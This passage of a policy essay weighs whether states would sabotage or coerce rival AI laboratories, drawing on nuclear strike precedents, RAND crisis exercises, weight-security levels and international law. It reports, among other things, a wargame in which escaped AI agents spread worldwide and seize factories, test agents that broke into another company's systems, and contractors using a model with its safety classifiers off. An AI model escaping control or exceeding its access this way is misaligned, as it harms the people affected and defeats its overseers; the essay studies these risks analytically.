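### Leaked research ideas

A method that halves the computing power needed for training helps a developer as much as doubling its chips. If Chinese engineers learned such a method from an American laboratory, it could make up for the destruction of half their training chips. The method might be simple enough for one person to remember, and no strike could remove that knowledge.

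Hendrycks and colleagues count research ideas and weights as a laboratory's most sensitive information. They describe how officials in an adversary country might refuse to let a visiting researcher leave without disclosing some of these ideas. People also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and *Against racing to AGI* notes that talent still moves between leading laboratories and between countries.

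Few criminal groups could train a frontier model even if they knew the methods, so leaked ideas make sabotage less effective mainly against states and large companies.

### Present misuse and future systems

Sabotage stops being an effective way to prevent misuse almost as soon as one careless holder has a copy of the model. That holder needs few chips to run the model, can hide the weights on ordinary equipment and can pass them on. If a single state has stolen the model and guards it well, the danger of misuse may still be small. If its data centres were bombed, the state would still have the file and would have less reason to be careful with it. After a public release, a strike can do nothing to prevent misuse of the model.

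Sabotage remains useful for longer as a way to delay the next, more dangerous system. Training that system still takes large sites, which satellites can find and which China in particular would struggle to replace. The delay would be shorter if developers had spare sites, and cheaper or distributed training would make any delay harder to achieve. The delay would also do little good unless people used the time to make the next system safer or to prepare for it.

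Suppose copies of a released model create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and the next model would add four percentage points a year. A strike that delayed the next model by six months would avoid about two points of risk and leave the existing 1% a year unchanged. If the developer rebuilt, a second strike would avoid at most another two points, and the attacker would risk a war each time.

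## What past preventive strikes and crisis exercises show

No government is known to have attacked a foreign laboratory to stop it from developing a more capable AI model. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which several states have carried out and others have considered. Officials have also rehearsed AI crises in exercises. Both kinds of evidence help show whether governments use force because they fear a rival's carelessness, or only because they fear its power.

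### Why states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They define an attack as force that a state authorises against a nuclear weapons programme to delay the country from acquiring a bomb. They then tested four explanations for these decisions statistically, which nobody had done before with a large set of cases.

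Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In 2020 Fox and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with the original data and code, and found the same strong link between attacks and earlier violent conflict between the two states. This confirms the calculation but can't show that the list of cases is complete.

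In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann adds examples of states that were not attacked. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but Israel did not bomb its nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. He also considers it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked its ally Britain in the early 1950s to delay the British bomb. Every country without nuclear weapons that did suffer such an attack had an undemocratic government.

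Some American officials worried about the character of the people who would control a bomb. Brent Scowcroft, the US National Security Advisor during the 1991 Gulf War, thought Saddam Hussein's "notoriously mercurial" behaviour made an Iraqi bomb more dangerous. This fear belongs to the power motive, although it comes close to a fear of carelessness. Scowcroft worried about what Hussein might choose to do with the weapon, not that Iraqi engineers would lose control of it.

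Some states that could have attacked foreign nuclear sites for safety reasons have used agreements, aid or membership conditions instead. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, other governments responded with an agreement on reporting accidents and later with money and technical help. As a condition of membership, the European Union made Lithuania promise to close a plant with reactors of the same type. When American officials feared that someone might steal Pakistan's nuclear weapons, they helped Pakistan guard them.

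Governments therefore seem to deal with carelessness through help and pressure. But these cases may understate how forcefully governments would react to dangerous AI. A reactor accident does not threaten every country's survival, and bombing a working reactor could release the fallout the attacker feared.

### Attacks that governments considered

Fuhrmann's survey includes many plans that governments considered seriously but did not carry out.

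| Period | State that considered an attack | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China | It decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | It had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility but did not use them |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China, by then a nuclear power | It did not attack |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | It asked for American help and did not get it |
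| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | It cancelled one approved raid at the last minute |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time |

President John F. Kennedy was deeply concerned about a Chinese bomb. His officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants. They held back partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China's programme continued undisturbed.

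Hendrycks and colleagues cite this case as a precedent for mutual sabotage. But it is poor evidence that a superpower would go through with an attack, because the United States backed down from attacking a much weaker country that did not yet have a bomb.

These decisions seem to conflict with the finding that retaliation and condemnation do not deter attacks. Indian officials, for example, refrained from bombing Pakistan partly because they feared international condemnation. The two may differ because Fuhrmann and Kreps include attacks that leaders only considered. Fear of the consequences could stop leaders from ordering an attack even if it might not stop them from planning one.

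Leaders who feel threatened enough may still accept great risks. William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense during the 1994 crisis over North Korea's nuclear program, later recalled that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

### How much the strikes delayed

During the Second World War, the Allies had to attack Germany's nuclear programme several times, even though they were targeting what they believed was its main bottleneck, the supply of heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. Their first commando raid, in 1942, failed. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant but set back production by only a few months. When the Germans tried to move the heavy water and equipment to safety, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

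In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied reactor that most observers considered the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was monitoring it. The monitoring did not reassure Israel. Inspectors can report how a country is using a reactor, but they can't guarantee what its government will do later. Inspections of AI laboratories would have the same limit.

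Israel's raid ended the threat from that reactor, but not Iraq's interest in a bomb. American aircraft attacked many Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991 but missed some, partly because the Americans didn't know where they were or that they existed. In 1993 American missiles hit a uranium enrichment plant that had survived the war largely intact. Israel's raid had therefore probably delayed one route to a bomb and encouraged Iraq to pursue another in secret. Some historians believe it also sped up the programme, because Hussein then gave it more people and money, but Fuhrmann notes that scholars still disagree about how effective the raid was.

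In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al Kibar. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, when it said that it would not let its enemies build weapons that threatened its existence. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about it, and there is no public evidence that it built another reactor. The attack is probably the clearest success among the strikes, though Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

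The terrorist group Islamic State later captured the area around al Kibar. Israel's attack may therefore have kept the group from seizing a reactor, but this was not Israel's stated reason. A government that strikes for reasons of power can sometimes unintentionally reduce the danger of theft.

Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. President George W. Bush thought that the air force could easily destroy it, but that an attack without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback". When Israel bombed the reactor instead, few leaders condemned the attack.

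Covert sabotage has also had limited results. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged perhaps 1,000 of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium, and the software spread to computers in many other countries.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it. Both governments said they were preventing Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, which Iran denies wanting. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan.

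The campaign did not end the dispute. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further attacks on nuclear sites. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in June the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was confident that inspectors would return because of an interim agreement between the United States and Iran. But in mid-November Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025.

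Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

The IAEA is especially worried about the underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never allowed the agency to inspect. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) says the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant at about the time the bombing began and had presumably planned it earlier, so the attacks may not be the reason Iran put this part of the programme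 underground.

EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency also can no longer establish the size, composition or location of Iran's highly enriched uranium stockpile. Its estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from the day the bombing began.

The attacks almost certainly delayed Iran's ability to enrich uranium at its known plants. They may also have made Iran more determined to build a bomb, but this is hard to judge because the inspectors who might have found out have no access to the most important sites. A government worried about a rival's power might accept losing this access in exchange for a delay. The loss would be more serious for a government worried about safety, because it would need to know how carefully the rival handled whatever survived.

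### Attacking a superpower

The nuclear cases are a weak guide to a conflict between the United States and China. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, so Israel could delay either programme with a single raid. Before the 2025 campaign, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy, and thought having to hit so many made success much less likely. The United States and China each have far more places where developers could train or run an AI model.

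None of the countries raided could retaliate with nuclear weapons either. American officials called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered attacking China in 1969, but neither government attacked. The only attack on a nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann's survey came during the Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear facility and missed. This restraint fits Burdette and Demelash's judgement that the probability of war over AI is low.

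There are also very few cases. States attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times between 1941 and 2007, but most of the attacks came during existing wars, and several hit the same targets. Israel carried out the only two surprise raids outside such wars. Leaders' public explanations are imperfect evidence too, because governments have good reason to describe an attack as self-defence.

### Data centres as targets

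In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage, and most accounts blamed Iran, which was attacking targets across the Gulf in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes. Amazon used the data centres to sell computing services to businesses and governments. No public evidence suggests that Iran was trying to stop anyone from developing a more capable AI model.

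The attacks show that inexpensive weapons can disable a data centre and that a state at war may target one, but they are not a precedent for a preventive strike on an AI project. If a future AI project used an ordinary commercial data centre that was then attacked, its owner might not be able to tell whether the attacker wanted to stop the project or chose the building only because it was expensive and American.

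### American officials in a simulated AI race

RAND has run exercises called *Infinite Potential*, in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council. Each session lasts two hours and usually has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Experts describe a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, the players agree on advice for the president, and the crisis then takes a new turn.

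*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the first turn, American spies report that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company tells the government that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct support.

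The players' advice depended on which danger they thought was greater. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Fear of a catastrophe made these players more interested in cooperation, although in theory it could also justify an attack.

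Players also disagreed about how much the first country to build AGI would gain. Those who expected a large advantage gave more serious thought to options that could make a crisis with China less stable, and some of their proposals would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The players wanted a quick way to find out whether the advantage would last. That would require, in part, an accurate estimate of how soon a rival could steal the model, although Predd and colleagues do not single out theft in their main findings.

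*Intelligence Rising*, a separate game about competition between governments and AI companies, is less reassuring. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. The game's developers say this has become a growing concern. The players who use force do so because they are losing the race, which is the power motive. The companies in the game also tend to stress safety to governments but often give it a lower priority internally.

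### A cyberattack by an unknown enemy

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which players did not know at first whether they faced a hostile government or an AI system that had escaped control. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

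In the first turn of the exercise, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players still had to advise the president, and their advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
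|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| An AI system outside anyone's control | Lock down computer networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

The players thought that these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking Chinese officials to help it search computer networks for a rogue AI. If it wrongly blamed China, it could make an enemy of the government whose help it needed most.

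How sure a government should be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose mobilising against China when an AI was responsible would do four times as much harm as cooperating with China when China was responsible. Mobilising would then make sense only if the government was more than 80% sure that China was responsible.

Uncertainty also made some players more willing to use force. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures. They needed time to identify the attacker but felt pressure to act before another attack killed more people.

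Stolen models could make such a mistake more likely. The players wanted a reliable way to identify the origin or owner of the AI agents, but a stolen model may be in the hands of someone other than its developer. If criminals stole a Chinese company's model and used it in an attack, investigators could correctly trace the model to China and still blame the wrong people. A model's origin would be weaker evidence of who was behind an attack if more people held copies.

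The players suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could take these steps at home while it investigated, without threatening anyone.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Players in all four runs tried to attack the agents but were unsure what would work. Their options ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

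All four groups also considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger. Players in one group noted that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications by then. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

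In another RAND exercise, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. Players debated whether restricting AI models would be more useful than focusing on the people most likely to misuse them. They most wanted better outbreak monitoring, which would help regardless of who had the model or how they had obtained it.

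None of these exercises can predict what a government would do. A player who recommends attacking China does not risk a nuclear war, and a two-hour discussion can't reproduce weeks of fear, exhaustion and political pressure. RAND's players represented only the American side, so none of them had to decide how China would respond. RAND uses the exercises mainly to find out what officials would need to know and what plans they lack. The exercises are better evidence about that than about the chance of a strike.

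### Mistaking restraint for an attack

Simulations with Chinese participants can reveal misunderstandings that an all-American exercise would miss. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private crisis simulation that Swaine helped to organise, in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing to fight. Similarly, if the United States moved its laboratories' backups to safer sites during an AI crisis to make an attack less tempting, Chinese officials might conclude that it was about to attack and expected retaliation.

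A recent incident shows how a false report about a dangerous technology can lead to military preparations. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) summarises a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Earlier in 2026, the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an analyst, using AI to help prepare an intelligence report, had misidentified the ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons.

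Biddle (2026), in the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, says that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and used a large language model to generate the report. The headline overstates the evidence, since nobody knows how China would have reacted if American forces had boarded the ship. The dispute did not involve a Chinese AI project, but a similar mistake could lead to a strike on one, and it would be harder to correct. Opening the ship's containers would have shown whether they held nuclear parts, but a data centre training a dangerous model contains much the same equipment as one running a shopping site's chatbot.

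## Poor security at a rival lab as a ground for demands and coercion

A stolen AI model could harm a country that had no part in building or stealing it. If criminals copied an American company's model and used it to shut down hospitals in Brazil, Brazilian patients would suffer because of the company's poor security. Brazil's government might therefore demand, before any theft, that the company guard its model weights better. If the company and the US government refused, Brazil might back its demand with sanctions, cyberattacks or threats of force.

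A developer could meet this demand and keep working. Brazil would also be fairly believable in making it, because it isn't competing for the lead in AI and would struggle to steal a frontier model itself. China would be in a more awkward position, since its spies are among those most likely to steal one.

A demand for better security makes sense only for models that developers keep private. As RAND points out, securing copies of a model has no value if anyone can download it. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a foreign government would first have to persuade them to stop. For now, such demands would mostly concern American companies.

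### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND proposed a scale for discussing how well a developer protects its model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government officials and security staff at AI companies. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and defined each level of the scale by the attackers that level would probably stop.

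| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers in guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people can reach the weights, and only through software that makes copying hard |
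| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Operations to which those agencies give top priority | Almost complete isolation of the systems that hold the weights |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Levels 4 and 5 differ in how much effort the attacker puts into a single target. Level 4 should stop the kind of operation that a leading agency can run more than 100 times a year, and level 5 should stop the rare ones to which it commits everything it has. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026 as a first attempt at detailed requirements for level 5, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

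### Where leading laboratories stand

Two people who described security reviews to the *Financial Times* in December 2026 said OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully reaches that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report.

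Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But the company conceded in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer had good enough security for models as capable as Anthropic's. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the admission fits Rosen's judgement.

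The companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes their recruitment of former intelligence staff. A proposal published by IFP, an American think tank, calls for a national sprint to level 5.

Security also slows research, which may explain why it has lagged. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a mild penalty for bad security, but feared losing their position if they fell behind. The researcher admitted having no direct knowledge of their thinking. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require them to.

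### Known thefts and attempts

The most serious public claim of weight theft comes from anonymous insiders, who told Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

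None of the cases cited demonstrably involved a state copying a frontier model's weights. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and others obtained a key that opened encrypted data on Microsoft's cloud servers. These cases show intent and skill. RAND also cites two early leaks of weights, for models from Meta and Mistral, but neither was state espionage.

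In more recent incidents, people used a model without having a copy of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off their access within 90 minutes. It could not have stopped them from using the model if they had copied the weights.

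eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Better protection of the weights would not stop distillation.

The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. State-backed intruders usually stay hidden for years, and security officials told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. Companies may also keep thefts quiet. The broadcaster KQED notes that no rule requires AI developers to tell the public when their own systems escape containment, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic have done so.

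A foreign government could therefore show that the laboratories are vulnerable, but would find it much harder to show that anyone had already been harmed.

### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The legal basis for a demand is a state's duty to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other countries. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal required serious harm, shown by clear and convincing evidence.

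The International Court of Justice widened the principle in 1949, when it ruled that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In 1946, two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors had died. Nobody proved who laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because its government must have known about them and had given no warning.

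Anyone applying these cases to a poorly guarded AI laboratory would have to establish several things.

The laboratory's government must have known of the danger. The US government could hardly deny knowing after the warnings of 2024 to 2026. It was also able to act. According to DW, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their release, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

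The government must also have failed to take reasonable care. A state that makes a proper effort does not breach this duty merely because a skilled thief succeeds. No treaty specifies which of RAND's levels counts as reasonable. Either side could cite Anthropic's statement that no developer is secure enough, as an admission of weakness or as a sign that the company is no worse than its competitors.

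The harm must follow from the failure. Fumes from the Trail smelter drifted across the border without anyone's further action, whereas a stolen model harms nobody until a thief decides to misuse it. An accident inside a laboratory could be a closer parallel to Trail. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. If such agents damaged a foreign hospital, the harm would not depend on a thief's decision.

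A government that complains about poor security before any theft may also have no breach to complain of. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens, so the complaint would need a separate rule that requires the security itself. Governments also disagree about whether the Corfu Channel duty is binding in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of experts listed a version of it among voluntary norms.

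A government whose own spies had stolen the model would have a particularly poor claim.

### Lawful pressure and unlawful force

Even without a breach, a government can respond with unfriendly but legal acts. It can expel diplomats, cancel scientific exchanges or bar the laboratory's products from its market, as long as no treaty forbids this. Brazil could take all of these steps in response to an American company whose security it distrusted, though they might have little effect on the company.

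If the other state has broken its duty, the injured state may also take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its obligations under a trade agreement. The 2001 articles strictly limit these. The injured state must normally call on the offender to comply and offer to negotiate. Its response can't involve force, must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end when the offender complies.

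A state might instead plead necessity to excuse a limited cyber operation, such as deleting a badly guarded copy of a model. It would have to show that this was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Hungary pleaded necessity after it abandoned a dam project on the Danube over environmental fears. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997, finding that Hungary had other ways to deal with the danger and that the danger was too uncertain, and estimates of the risk of AI theft are at least as uncertain.

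Force is much harder to justify. The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, except in self-defence if an armed attack occurs or with the Security Council's permission. Poor security is not an armed attack, so it does not meet the condition for self-defence. Since the ban covers threats, a demand such as "secure your laboratory or we will bomb it" would also be illegal.

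Some governments and lawyers think a state may defend itself shortly before an attack begins. They usually rely on the *Caroline* affair, which also started when a state failed to control private individuals. In 1837 Americans were using a steamboat, the *Caroline*, to supply rebels in Canada, and the US government had not stopped them. British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and killed an American. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

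Poor security at a laboratory can't meet that test. Nobody knows whether or when someone will steal the model, or what the thief will do with it, and there is plenty of time to deliberate. If a terrorist group had already stolen the model and was about to use it, a state would have a stronger case for attacking the group, but still no right to attack the developer. Mueller makes the same distinction in a footnote in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, saying that pre-emptive war may be legal but merely preventive war usually is not.

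The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor as a violation of the UN Charter. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing mines from Albanian waters without consent, even though Albania's failure to warn of the mines had led to the deaths of British sailors. By analogy, a state that broke into a foreign laboratory to protect or delete the model weights there could be acting illegally even if its complaint about the laboratory's security was correct.

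Powerful states sometimes ignore these rules. But a government that starts with evidence, negotiation and lawful pressure is more likely to win support from other countries, and it gives the laboratory time to improve its security.

### Why a threat also needs a promise

A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it from punishment. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2024) uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the difficulty of making both the threat and this assurance believable. The steps that make a threat convincing, such as moving forces into position or denouncing the target in public, can also convince the target that it will be attacked whatever it does.

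Suppose an attack would do the target 100 units of harm and complying would do it 10. If the target expects a 60% chance of attack when it refuses and 5% when it complies, complying reduces the expected harm from an attack by 55 units, so it complies. If the attacker's elaborate preparations raise these chances to 90% and 85%, the threat is more believable, but complying reduces that expected harm by only 5 units, so the target refuses.

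Libya is often cited as a warning against disarming. It gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korean officials said publicly that Libya had been foolish to disarm.

Complying with a demand for better security would leave an AI laboratory stronger, which is an advantage over the demand that Libya give up its weapons programmes. The laboratory would keep its model and probably become harder to sabotage. But if the demand included inspections, the laboratory would have to show foreigners where its weights are and how it guards them, and it would reasonably worry that the inspectors were looking for targets to attack.

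The target may also doubt that better security will end the demands. A government that fears the rival's power will still fear it once the laboratory is secure, and may then demand a limit on the model's abilities or a pause in training. A narrow demand with a clear test would be more believable than a general call for responsible behaviour.

### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes three broad responses for a state that fears an attack on its AI projects. A government facing demands about its laboratories has the same three options.

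A state can protect its AI projects with air defences, hidden or hardened sites, and spare capacity. Most of these measures work regardless of what the other side does, but the state has to pay for them in advance, and they may slow its research. An attacker can also target whichever weak point remains. Mueller adds that denial depends on attacks being reasonably expensive. A rival that can attempt a cyberattack cheaply may try even if the attack will probably fail.

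Protection against attack overlaps only partly with protection against theft. Guards and strict access rules help with both, but thick concrete does not stop a dishonest employee, and concealing a facility makes it harder to prove that its security has improved.

The state can threaten to retaliate, which may cost less because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. But the threat is less believable against small or deniable attacks, and retaliating only against the attacker's AI may not be enough to deter an attack. Mueller and colleagues compare the result to a chess exchange in which a player who is behind happily gives up a rook for the opponent's queen. Threats also leave the laboratory as easy to rob as before, so they don't address the original complaint.

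Or it can reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology, explaining its plans or letting others check its work. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, so that each side loses something by cheating. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals will trust actions more than words.

States will probably combine these responses, but some of them conflict. Mueller notes that a state can't protect itself as much as possible and also reassure its rival by remaining vulnerable. He finds measures that protect an AI industry attractive because most of them add little offensive power. That is true of guards and backups, but he underrates how threatening better protection of the weights might look to a rival. If Chinese leaders were relying on espionage to keep up, an American laboratory that shut out their spies would look more threatening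 to them even if it acquired no weapons.

### American help for Pakistan

The United States responded to fears of nuclear theft in Pakistan mainly with aid. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in August 2001, and after the attacks of 11 September American officials worried that al-Qaeda might obtain a weapon or nuclear material. In November 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included training, fences, detection equipment and night-vision goggles.

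Pakistan accepted it but would not show the Americans where its weapons were, so they could not fully check how it used the equipment. American officials also debated whether to share the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Pakistani officials suspected that such locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

Threats would have been a poor alternative, because the weapons already existed and the United States needed Pakistan's cooperation in Afghanistan. Concerns about power also gave the United States little motive to make threats, since Pakistan had built its arsenal to deter India and the Americans mostly feared what thieves would do with it.

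Pakistan still worried that the United States might try to seize the weapons. In 2011 Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* that Pakistan was moving some of them in ordinary-looking vans with little visible protection, partly to hide them from the Americans. Pakistan rejected the account. If the account was accurate, fear of American force had made the weapons easier to steal, although the aid was meant to prevent theft.

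Aid between the United States and China would be harder, since neither would trust the other's security software in its best laboratory. Published guidance avoids some of this suspicion, because a Chinese developer can apply RAND's recommendations without letting an American into the building. But outsiders can't verify from the guidance alone that the developer has followed it.

### What better security takes away from a rival

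Security improvements that keep criminals out can also protect the developer's lead. American supporters of tighter security say so openly. Harris and Harris write that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose", and they want a secure national project that could give the United States a decisive, possibly permanent, advantage. A Chinese official who read this would find it hard to see better security as benefiting the rest of the world.

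Security also hides a lab's work from rival governments. Harris and Harris think that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. If tighter security cut off that knowledge, China's leaders would have to guess how far US labs had got, and might assume the worst.

Harris and Harris expect many of the necessary security measures to take months or years. A rival would see some of the work and know that its chance to steal the model was disappearing. It might rush to steal what it could or, if it saw no other way to avoid falling behind, consider a strike before the laboratory was secure.

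The table uses invented figures to illustrate when meeting the demand makes the rival more afraid. As in the earlier formula, a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, and its chance is 5% from the original project, plus 15% more if careless holders get the model. As security improves, the chance that careless holders get it falls from 30% to 10% and then to zero, while the chance that the rival state's spies get it falls from 80% to 70% and then to 10%.

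| Security at the laboratory | Rival's expected loss if an unmatched lead would cost it 100 | Rival's expected loss if it would cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Just below level 3 | 115 | 97 |
| Level 3 | 95 | 68 |
| Level 5 | 140 | 59 |

A rival that greatly fears the other side's power is safest if the laboratory stops at security level 3, while one that cares mostly about catastrophe wants level 5. A government's demands are therefore a clue to its motive. If Chinese officials pressed American companies to keep out everyone, including Chinese spies, they would be giving up a valuable chance to steal models in order to prevent misuse. A demand that left room for their own spies would be weaker evidence of concern for safety.

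### A demand limited to terrorist-proof security

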